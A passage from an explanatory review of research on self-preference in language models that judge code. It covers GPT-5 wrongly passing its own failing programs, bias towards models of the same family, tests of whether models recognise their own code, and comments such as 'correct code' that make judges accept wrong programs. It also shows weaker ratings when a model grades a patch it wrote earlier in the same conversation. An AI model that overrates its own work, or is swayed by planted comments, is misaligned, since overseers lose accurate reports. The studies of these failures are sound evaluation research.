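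A judge with a low ratio can also be inaccurate. Qwen 3 235B shows no self-preference, but its accuracy of 65% is below the 73% that a judge would get by answering "pass" every time. It makes few false passes, so most of its errors must be false failures. By a rough calculation, it predicted failure on about 46% of the tests that programs had passed.

The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is too narrow because it treats the failed tests as independent. A single bug can make a program fail dozens of tests, and a judge that overlooks the bug will probably mispredict many of those results.

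### Are GPT-5's mistakes just harder to spot?

GPT-5's programs passed 94% of the tests, and the mistakes that remain may be subtler than a weaker model's. To check this, Pombal and colleagues calculated the twelve judges' average accuracy on each program and grouped the programs by it. Stronger models' mistakes are evidently harder to judge. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs on which the judges' average accuracy was below 70%, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's.

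If that were the whole explanation, the ratio should fall to about 1 when the comparison is limited to equally difficult programs. These are the ratios within the four groups that the paper highlights:

| Judge | 50–60% (hardest) | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.74 | 14.66 | 7.36 | 0.00 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.13 | 1.98 | 3.98 | 7.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 2.06 | 2.76 |
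| Qwen 3 235B | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 2.28 |

GPT-5's ratio stays between about 7 and 15 in three of the groups, so difficulty explains only part of it. The ratio is zero in the easiest group, where GPT-5 failed about 72 tests and marked none of them as passed, so it doesn't accept everything it writes.

For GPT-oss-120B, the ratio of 1.13 in the hardest of these groups suggests that difficulty explains its self-preference on hard programs. But in a still harder group in the appendix, from 40% to 50%, the ratio is 8.36. That group contains only 29 programs by all twelve authors together, so this irregular pattern may mostly reflect which few programs ended up in each group.

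The grouping has other weaknesses. A program counts as hard if weak judges get it wrong, even when their mistake is rejecting correct results, as Qwen 3 235B often did. The judge's own errors also affect the grouping. If GPT-5 misjudges every test for one of its programs, the average drops by about 8 percentage points, which is nearly enough to move the program into a harder group.

A stricter check compares two models' solutions only on tests that both failed, so the problem and the input are the same. GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass for its own solutions 5.5 times as often as for Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 209 such tests, 7.1 times as often as for GPT-oss-120B's on 221 tests, and 12.3 times as often as for Qwen 3 235B's on 247 tests. The intervals around these ratios are wide (3.1 to 12.8 for the comparison with Claude), but all are well above 1.

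Even here, some of the false passes may be correct verdicts. All twelve models failed the same roughly 150 tests, nearly half of GPT-5's failures. Some of these tests may be very hard, but others may expect the wrong output. If GPT-5 wrote a correct program for a problem with a faulty test and the other models didn't, it would be right to pass its own program and reject theirs. The ratio would still count this as self-preference.

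### Why difficulty explained more in the earlier experiment

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, judges voted for other models' wrong programs nearly as often as for their own. That result is closer to Pombal and colleagues' findings than GPT-5's ratio suggests. Across their twelve judges, the average false-pass rate is 39.5% for a judge's own code and 28.3% for unrelated models' code. By the earlier study's arithmetic, general leniency would account for about 72% of the false passes on a judge's own code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's two rates differ by 13 percentage points, close to the 10 points by which Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own wrong programs on MBPP+.

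The two OpenAI models stand out partly because the comparison uses ratios. GPT-oss-120B has a higher ratio than Llama 4 Maverick (5.97 compared with 1.34) but a smaller difference (17 points compared with 20). GPT-5 has both the largest ratio and the largest difference, which is 36 points. No judge in the earlier study could reject 98% of other models' failures, so that study couldn't have found a case like GPT-5's.

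The comparison groups also differ. The earlier study compared wrong programs for the same problem, while the main ratio here covers all the failures of unrelated models, including many obvious failures. Restricting the comparison to tests that both models failed is closer to the earlier study's approach, and it reduces GPT-5's ratio considerably but does not eliminate the effect.

The question format is a less likely reason. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in yes-or-no questions on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. The earlier study used pairwise comparisons, so its format alone should have made its judges look more biased.

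A judge's ratio can also rise because the judge improves. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used more reasoning on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to about 92% and its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. It evidently became better at finding other models' failures than its own.

### Making the same mistake twice

GPT-5 could predict that its own programs pass many tests they actually fail, even without any preference for its own code. If it misreads a problem in the same way when writing the program and when judging it, like the model that overlooks the word "distinct", its faulty program will seem correct to it. Tracing the program and comparing its output with the expected output would reveal the error, but a judge may not check so carefully when the program already seems correct.

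The same can happen with speed. A program that compares every pair of 200,000 numbers makes about 20 billion comparisons and will exceed most time limits. A model that underestimated the running time when writing the program may well make the same mistake when judging it.

None of the controls rules out this explanation. Grouping programs by difficulty doesn't ensure that they contain the same mistakes, and two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. For example, GPT-5's program might print a wrong number while Qwen's crashes. If GPT-5 passed other models' programs as often as its own when they produced the same wrong output, a shared mistake would be the likely cause.

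There is good evidence that models repeat their own mistakes when they write code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write several programs for each of 224 contest problems. If programs $i$ and $j$ fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests, and their failures are unrelated, they should share about $F_iF_j/T$ failures. The researchers measure how far the actual number $O_{ij}$ is from this:

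$$Z_{ij}=\frac{O_{ij}-F_iF_j/T}{\sqrt{\dfrac{F_iF_j(T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2(T-1)}}}$$

If two programs each fail five of 20 tests, they should share 1.25 failures on average by chance. If they share four, the score is 3.2, which is unlikely to be chance. The average score in the study was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on unusual inputs, such as inputs of the maximum size. Some of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, which the formula ignores. But programs by the same model overlapped more than programs by different models, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on unusual ones. For GPT-oss-120B, the difference on unusual inputs was 1.47.

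Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two programs can therefore share a mistake even when they fail different tests. On another problem, 254 programs were too slow, and four of the models had written 209 of them.

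Stronger models made more distinctive mistakes in this study, which could explain why the ratio is so large for GPT-5 and close to 1 for several weaker judges, even if none of them favours itself. If a weak model's mistakes are common ones, it will overlook them in everyone's code, while the few mistakes a strong model overlooks may occur mainly in its own code.

Nogueira and colleagues studied models as authors, but there is evidence from exam questions that shared mistakes also affect models' judgments. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges decided without an answer key whether other models' written answers were correct. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted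 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Strong models' mistakes may not always be distinctive. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, the opposite of what Nogueira and colleagues found for code. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, often including an especially tempting one, while a program can go wrong in many ways.

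### Judging models from the same family

If shared mistakes matter, a judge should also be lenient towards models with similar training. Pombal and colleagues calculated the ratio for each judge's family, and it was above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges. GPT-5 had the highest ratio at 11.91, followed by GPT-oss-120B at 8.95, while the two Claude models had 1.70 and 1.62.

By the paper's definition, these figures exclude the judge's own code, but GPT-5's figure fits the direct comparison with GPT-oss-120B only if it includes GPT-5's own code. With that code removed, GPT-5's ratio for GPT-oss-120B's code is about 3.7. The same correction raises GPT-oss-120B's ratio for GPT-5's code from 8.95 to about 11.9, which means GPT-oss-120B predicted passes for about 40% of the tests that GPT-5's code failed. Even with the published figure, it would have predicted passes for about 30% of them, compared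 with 20% of the tests that its own code failed.

GPT-oss-120B was therefore more lenient towards GPT-5's code than towards its own, which self-preference can't explain. The two OpenAI models may misunderstand the same problems, or GPT-5's mistakes may be hard for any judge to find. Comparing Claude's and Gemma's predictions on the same failed tests would help decide between these explanations, because those two models should wrongly predict a pass less often if the misunderstanding is specific to OpenAI's models.

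Family bias also appears in judgments of ordinary text. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine models rated answers and summaries that people had also rated. GPT and Claude judges gave models from their own families higher scores than the human ratings justified, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Controlling for answer length hardly changed these results.

### Length, familiarity and self-recognition

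Pombal and colleagues also tested whether a property of the text could explain the self-preference. For all twelve judges together, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Longer programs are harder to trace and usually belong to harder problems, so the increase may be another effect of difficulty.

The other two tests used only the nine open models, excluding GPT-5 and Claude. The researchers measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable quarter of programs, the ratio was still 1.48, so judges favoured their own code even over other code that was similarly predictable to them. Few of the judges' own programs were in the other three quarters, so the ratios there are unreliable.

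The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written a given program. The ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. This is consistent with recognition leading to favouritism, but a judge may also be more likely to claim a program when it agrees with the solution. A tendency to answer "yes" to both questions would produce the same pattern.

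### Panels of judges

A panel dilutes any one judge's bias, because a majority has to agree. Pombal and colleagues combined the largest model from each of the five families and compared the panel's false-pass ratio for each member's code with that member's own:

| Author of the code | Judging itself, LiveCodeBench | Panel, LiveCodeBench | Judging itself, IFEval | Panel, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
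| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On code, the panel significantly reduced the ratio for every member except Qwen. On IFEval, the changes were small, and none was significant on its own.

The remaining 4.18 for GPT-5 is probably not all self-preference. GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so the panel can mark a failed test as passed only if at least two models from other companies do too. The panel was most lenient towards the strongest author and strictest with Gemma and Llama, which fits with strong models' mistakes being harder for every judge to find. That difficulty may also explain much of GPT-5's original ratio of 20, although the panel's figure can't separate it exactly from self-preference.

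The paper's analysis doesn't establish its claim that panels help mainly because they include accurate judges. It relates the composition of 2,497 possible panels to the average of the members' individual ratios, not to the bias of their combined verdict. More accurate panels also had higher average ratios, which is unsurprising because GPT-5 is among the most accurate judges and has the highest ratio.

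A panel can also cost accuracy. If the five judges made their errors on code independently, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time, no more often than GPT-5 alone. Their errors are unlikely to be independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

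$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel reached 77.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone reached 84.2%.

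## Whether models recognise their own code or favour its style

When neither the prompt nor the conversation reveals who wrote a program, only something in the code can lead a judge to favour its own. Research on ordinary text offers two theories. One is that the judge recognises its own writing and favours it for that reason. The other is that the judge favours whatever is familiar to it, and its own writing is usually the most familiar.

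### Two theories from ordinary text

The recognition theory comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who asked three models to pick out their own news summaries. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time without special training. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. On one set of articles, 500 training examples raised GPT-3.5's recognition score from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference for its own summaries from 0.58 to 0.90. When the prompt attributed GPT-4's summaries to the other writer, GPT-4's preference for them fell from 0.73 to 0.32, though on a second set of articles it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89.

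The training results are less conclusive than they look. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two summaries, a task unrelated to authorship. On the second set of articles, its recognition score then fell to 0.17 and its preference for its own summaries to 0.19. The researchers take this as further evidence that recognition and preference go together. But all these questions used similar prompts with "1" or "2" as the answer, so a trained model may have kept applying the rule it had just learned, regardless of the question.

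The familiarity theory comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They measured familiarity by perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the judge gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 10 if every token has a probability of one tenth. Four of the six open models analysed favoured low-perplexity chatbot answers more strongly than people did, and this preference was about as strong whether the judge or another model had written the answers. One of the four, an early model from the OpenAssistant project, still tended to underrate its own answers, so a preference for low-perplexity text doesn't always lead to self-preference.

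Of the eight models in that study, GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with human voters on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other, a difference of 0.52. The researchers couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so they couldn't test their explanation on it. The 0.52 may be too high, because voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, and the remaining 278 probably include many close calls, on which even an unbiased judge would often disagree with the voters.

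If recognition causes the bias, a judge that can't tell which program is its own should have none, whereas if familiarity causes it, the judge should favour any program written the way it would write it. The LiveCodeBench results don't show which explanation is right, because the judges were more lenient towards programs they recognised but also favoured their own among similarly familiar ones.

### Asking a model whether it wrote a program

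In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested whether five models could recognise their own code. DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to 257 MBPP exercises and to problems from two other Python benchmarks, HumanEval and DS-1000. Each model then saw one solution at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it had written it. A third of the solutions were its own, and the rest came from two of the other models.

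With this mixture, a model that always answers "no" is right 66.7% of the time without recognising anything. The researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of program equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{y_{\text{own}}+(1-y_{\text{others}})}{2}$$

Here $y_{\text{own}}$ is the share of its own programs that the model claims, and $y_{\text{others}}$ is the share of other models' programs that it claims. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, and so does one that guesses. These are the results on MBPP:

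| Model | Says "yes" to own code | Says "yes" to others' code | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2% | 65.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 29% | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 76% | 72% | 43.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 80% | 42.5% | 53.8% |

Haiku almost always answers "no" when asked whether it wrote a program and Gemini usually answers "yes", so by raw accuracy Haiku seems to be the best at recognising its own code and Gemini the worst. GPT-5 never answered "yes" for any of 1,668 programs. Answering "no" every time would have given it a raw accuracy of 66.7%, and it scored lower only because it refused to answer about 10% of the time, which counts as an error.

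Across all three benchmarks, balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%. The highest value was Grok's on DS-1000, where it labelled 89% of its own programs and 72% of other models' programs as its own. Only this result and Grok's 54% on HumanEval remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Yes-or-no answers could still miss some ability to recognise code, because GPT-5, for example, might give "yes" a slightly higher probability for its own programs without ever answering "yes".

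### In pairs, models claim the longer program

The models seemed to do much better when they saw two solutions to the same MBPP exercise and had to pick their own. GPT-5 picked its own program over Grok's in 81.9% of pairs. But other combinations were far below the 50% expected from guessing:

| Model asked | Other author | Own program is longer | Picks its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
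| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 47.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | GPT-5 | 2% | 41.1% |

Across all 14 combinations, a model's success at identifying its own program correlated at 0.93 with how often that program was the longer one. Haiku seemed to recognise its code when it was paired with DeepSeek's short programs, but when it was paired with GPT-5's, Haiku usually claimed GPT-5's program as its own. Always choosing the longer program would have identified GPT-5's code in 97.5% of its pairs with Grok, more often than GPT-5 itself did.

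Longer solutions also tend to have more documentation, so the models may be relying on that rather than on length. All of GPT-5's solutions had a docstring, a short text at the start of a Python function that explains what it does, compared with 17% of Grok's. When only one program in a pair with Grok had a docstring, GPT-5 claimed that program as its own 85.4% of the time. Against Haiku and Gemini, which also document nearly everything, it picked the longer program about half the time and did no better than chance at recognising its own code.

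The models were also wrong about each other's style. Barkhordar and Thapa showed GPT-5.3-Codex two programs, told it that one was by Claude Opus 4.6 and the other by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which was Opus's. It was right in only 7.8% of cases. It could clearly tell the two styles apart, but it usually attributed the documented program to Opus, which had documented just 7 of its 257 solutions. The smaller Claude Haiku does document nearly all of its code, so the judge may have attributed Haiku's style to Opus.

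Results like these are easy to inflate by accident. An early version of that prompt always named solution A's author first. Most judges scored between 86% and 99%, and the researchers had to discard the runs.

Stronger models may be better at recognising their own work. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models on four kinds of task, including programming problems from BigCodeBench. When shown their own answer alongside another, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked their own about 80% of the time or more on every kind of task. When shown a single text, Opus still did well on the other three kinds of task but much worse on code.

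When models had to pick their own answer from a pair, much of their success came from choosing the better one. They did well against weaker rivals and worse than chance against stronger ones. St. Amand and colleagues estimate that against an equally strong rival, the average model would pick its own answer about 60% of the time. Some of this may be real recognition, but they didn't control for length, so the advantage over chance may come from the same cues that *Style, Not Self* found.

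Their training experiment is better evidence that recognition can cause self-preference. They trained three models to recognise their own text and then had them rank answers to 805 general instructions, a different task from the one in training. GPT-OSS-20B moved its own answers up by as much as 0.76 places and Qwen 3 30B by 0.45. When the researchers instead trained GPT-OSS-20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the APPS plot, ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training. Training on code had weaker and less consistent effects than training on conversations. Strengthening recognition can therefore bias some models, but this doesn't show that recognition is the usual cause of self-preference in models without such training.

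### A blind preference test with a neutral judge

To measure preference itself, Barkhordar and Thapa showed pairs of MBPP solutions to three judges: the two models that wrote them and a neutral third model. They did not tell the judges which model wrote each solution. They instructed the judges to choose the better solution, considering correctness first, and to ignore comments, docstrings and formatting unless they affected correctness.

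If $P_J(X)$ is how often judge $J$ chooses the program by author $X$, the combined self-preference of authors $X$ and $Y$ is

$$\Delta=P_X(X)-P_Y(X)=\big(P_X(X)-P_Z(X)\big)+\big(P_Z(X)-P_Y(X)\big)$$

where $Z$ is the neutral judge. The first bracket is how much more often $X$ chooses its own program than the neutral judge does, and the second is the same figure for $Y$. If $X$'s code is simply better and everyone notices, all three judges choose it equally often and $\Delta$ is zero.

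| Authors X and Y | Neutral judge | X chooses X's code | Neutral judge chooses X's code | Y chooses X's code | Combined self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 63.4% | 64.2% | +11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 45.9% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.3% | 72.9% | 61.6% | +4.7 |
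| GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 70.5% | 71.8% | −0.9 |

Only the first pair has a significant combined effect. Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's in about 191 of the 254 pairs of programs, and Gemini chose Haiku's in about 161. Better code doesn't explain the difference, because the combined effect was just as large (11.4 points) on the 228 pairs in which both programs passed the tests or both failed.

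The likely reason is that Haiku favours documented code, despite the instruction to ignore documentation. When only one program had a docstring, Haiku chose it 84% of the time. It did so 76% of the time when Gemini and DeepSeek had written the programs, so the preference isn't limited to its own work. Haiku didn't favour its own code over Gemini's, which is also well documented.

The neutral judge has its own preferences, so the individual figures are less reliable than the combined one. In the third row, Haiku was the neutral judge and chose Gemini's documented code more often than Gemini itself did. This makes Gemini appear to underrate its own code by 6.7 points and DeepSeek appear to overrate its own by 11.4, although the combined figure is only 4.7.

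DeepSeek's choices are hard to explain by familiarity. Its own code is terse, so terse code should be familiar to it, but it preferred the rival's program in 62% to 72% of cases against all three rivals. Barkhordar and Thapa didn't measure perplexity, so familiarity may still have had some influence, but other features evidently mattered more.

### What happens when the style is removed

The researchers then removed most of the style from every solution automatically. They deleted docstrings, comments and type hints (notes stating what kind of data a function expects), gave local variables neutral names and standardised the formatting. Here is an invented solution to the exercise about the second-largest distinct number, before and after the same changes:

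```python
# Before
def second_largest(numbers: list[int]) -> int | None:
    """Find the second-largest distinct number in a list."""
    # A set removes the duplicates
    unique_values = sorted(set(numbers))
    if len(unique_values) < 2:
        return None
    return unique_values[-2]

# After
def second_largest(v0):
    v1 = sorted(set(v0))
    if len(v1) < 2:
        return None
    return v1[-2]
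```

The function keeps its name because the tests call it. Both versions do the same thing, and in the study every model solved exactly as many exercises after the changes as before.

Haiku no longer favoured its own programs more than Gemini, the neutral judge, did. Haiku now chose them over DeepSeek's in 47.8% of pairs, and Gemini did so in 48.9%. Gemini had chosen Haiku's original code 63.4% of the time, so it apparently favoured Haiku's style too, though less than Haiku did.

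Most signs of recognition disappeared too. GPT-5 correctly identified its own program in 45.2% of pairs with Grok, down from 81.9%, though its program was still longer in about 85% of them. This suggests it had relied on documentation more than length. Haiku remained below chance against GPT-5 because it kept choosing the longer program as its own.

The stripped code still contained clues about which model wrote it. A simple statistical classifier trained on short sequences of characters could tell GPT-5's stripped programs from those of the other four models 93% to 96% of the time. The models don't seem to use these clues when asked which program is theirs.

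The test after stripping is less precise than the original because Haiku's and DeepSeek's programs became identical in 72 pairs, leaving 184 for comparison. The combined self-preference was still 4.3 points, which is not significantly different from zero, but a test with so few pairs could easily miss a bias of that size. Removing everything at once also doesn't show which feature mattered, and code full of names like `v0` may not look like any model's work.

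The programs were also short, averaging 7 to 20 lines, and most of the models were small or fast versions. GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the judges, and in the preference test it was paired only with DeepSeek. It showed no self-preference there, which makes a preference for its own style a less likely reason for its false passes on LiveCodeBench. But contest programs are longer, and a bias that appears only when a model misunderstands a hard problem would hardly show up on beginners' exercises.

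### Comments and names that sway code judges

Style can also affect verdicts on code that no model wrote. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected human solutions to beginners' contest problems, with 200 correct and 200 wrong programs in each of five programming languages. They removed all comments and then made superficial changes that didn't affect what the programs did. The judges reasoned in writing before deciding whether each program was correct. For Python, these are the shares of wrong programs that they accepted:

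| Change to the wrong program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 36.5% | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| Comment "correct code" | 49.0% | 48.2% | 34.7% | 41.9% |
| Comment that an expert wrote it | 39.2% | 39.8% | 18.7% | 16.5% |
| Comment that a beginner wrote it | 29.0% | 32.2% | 13.2% | 15.1% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 44.6% | 48.2% | 31.0% | 18.1% |
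| Comments describing a different task | 17.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% | 7.0% |

A two-word comment made Llama 3.1 70B accept two and a half times as many wrong programs. Llama 3.1 8B was even more sensitive to it, and its accuracy changed by an average of 28.7 percentage points. Comments that described the wrong task made the judges stricter without improving their judgement, because they also rejected more correct programs. For example, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs fell from 84.7% to 60.5%.

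The results with random variable names count against the familiarity theory. A name like `qzvkhtwmxrpl` is much less predictable than `total`, at least the first time it appears, so a judge that favoured familiar text should have accepted fewer wrong programs, but all four judges accepted more. Moon and colleagues suggest that models may treat long names as a sign of sophisticated code.

Large amounts of unused code had a similar effect. Adding eight functions that the program never called raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong programs from 36.5% to 53.4%. A single extra function had no consistent effect across judges and languages.

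Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging made it less sensitive to the superficial changes, which shifted its accuracy on wrong programs by 4.1 points on average, down from 8.4. But its accuracy on the unchanged programs, correct and wrong together, fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. These judges are no longer current, and Farrag cites the better results of reasoning models as a reason to measure such effects again.

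Moon and colleagues didn't study self-preference, but their results show how it could arise without a model recognising its own code. A model that writes reassuring comments in its code will gain from them when it judges itself, but also when other models judge it, which isn't self-preference. The experiment that replaced a judge's wrong program with another model's can't distinguish self-preference from this general effect of comments. If only the judge's own program had such comments, the judge would seem biased even if they also swayed every other judge. Adding a neutral judge, as in the blind preference test, would separate the two.

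### Disguising who wrote the answer

If superficial cues cause the bias, disguising them should reduce it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this mainly on reading comprehension. Two models each answered a multiple-choice question about a long text and explained their choice, and one of them then judged both answers. The study focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

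Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judges somewhat better at choosing the correct answer. Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. The same swaps had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and people saw no difference in quality, so the swaps probably hadn't just made the answers worse.

The researchers then had the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the same style. They expected the bias to shrink again, but it grew. They argue that once the style is the same, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with, which is usually its own. The rewriting may also have weakened the other model's argument, since the judge was paraphrasing a conclusion it had rejected.

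Another test paired each model's choice with the other model's explanation. The three larger models were more likely to accept the correct choice when they had written the explanation that came with it. The wording of an answer therefore mattered to them even when it supported a conclusion they had not reached.

Renaming variables and deleting comments may stop a judge model from favouring a style, but it won't correct errors the model makes because it misread the problem.

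Mahbub and Feng also ran a small experiment on MBPP+, using solutions from the study by Chen and colleagues. Another model rewrote the judge's own wrong programs in a different style, for example by turning a loop into a single expression, while keeping their comments and their output on the tests. The table shows how often the judge then chose the rival's correct program, and how often it could pick out its own when asked:

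| Judge | Rival | Chooses correct program, original | Chooses correct program, restyled | Recognises own program, original | Recognises own program, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 37.2% | 37.2% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.7% | 35.3% | 42.9% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 39.0% | 50.0% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7% | 54.5% | 13.6% | 14.3% |

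Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker recognition, but the figures for Llama 3.3 70B don't fit that explanation well. Before the restyling, the model recognised its own program next to GPT-4o's in only 6.9% of cases, yet it preferred that program in 61% of its decisions. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, restyling raised its accuracy from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its recognition stayed at about 14%. The new style may have made the code less appealing or the bug easier to see. The sample is also small, since those accuracy figures fit 5 and 12 correct choices out of 22. The paper doesn't report how other models judged the restyled programs, so it is unclear whether the new style affected only the model that wrote them or would have made any judge more critical.

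## Grading a patch in the conversation that produced it

In the experiments on code so far, the judge received each program in a new prompt, as if someone else had supplied it. But developers who work with a coding agent often let it write a change and then ask in the same conversation whether the change is correct. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how this affects the verdict. GPT-5's ratings separated its working patches from its faulty ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, but less well when the patch was part of GPT-5's own output earlier in the same conversation.

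### Three places for the same patch

Each model received bug reports from SWE-bench along with the relevant files, and wrote one patch per report. The reports were limited to ones that an older Llama model with 70 billion parameters had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked.

The models then rated the patches from 0 to 10 (the printed prompt starts at 1). A 9 or 10 means that the patch should pass every test, and a 7 or 8 that it should pass most of them. The researchers used three layouts:

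| | Fresh conversation | Next turn | Same reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asks | To rate "a proposed code patch" for a bug report | To rate "the above patch" | To write a patch for a bug report and then rate it |
| Where the patch is | In the user's message | In the model's previous reply | In the same reply as the rating |
| Who seems to have written it | Nobody in particular | The model | The model |

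The next-turn layout inserts a saved patch into the conversation as if the model had just written it. The patch can be the model's own or another model's.

The effect being tested differs from a preference for one's own style. A judge that favours documented code should favour it equally in all three layouts, because the docstrings, the variable names and the bugs are the same. If the rating changes, the cause must be the conversation around the patch. The judge also sees no rival program, so it could overrate its own patches in this way without preferring them to another model's.

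The account of the same-reply layout is not entirely consistent. According to the method section, the model writes and rates the patch in one reply, but the limitations section mentions patches from runs in which the model had not been asked for a rating. Khullar and colleagues think this may have made the measured effect smaller than it would be in practice.

### How well the ratings separate right from wrong

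The main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(r_{\text{pass}}>r_{\text{fail}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{pass}}=r_{\text{fail}})$$

Here $r$ is the rating. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

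When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. Out of 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the ratings put about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in the wrong order, counting a tie as half an error. The paper gives no margins of error, so the small difference between the next turn and the same reply may be due to chance.

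An invented example with six patches shows what happens to the ratings:

| Patch | Tests | Rating in a fresh conversation | Rating in the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passes | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | passes | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | passes | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | fails | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | fails | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | fails | 2 | 2 |

In the fresh conversation, every passing patch has a higher rating than every failing one, so the AUROC is 1. In the next turn, patch 4 ties with patch 3, and the AUROC falls to 8.5 out of 9, or 0.94. A team that merges everything rated 8 or higher would now merge a faulty patch.

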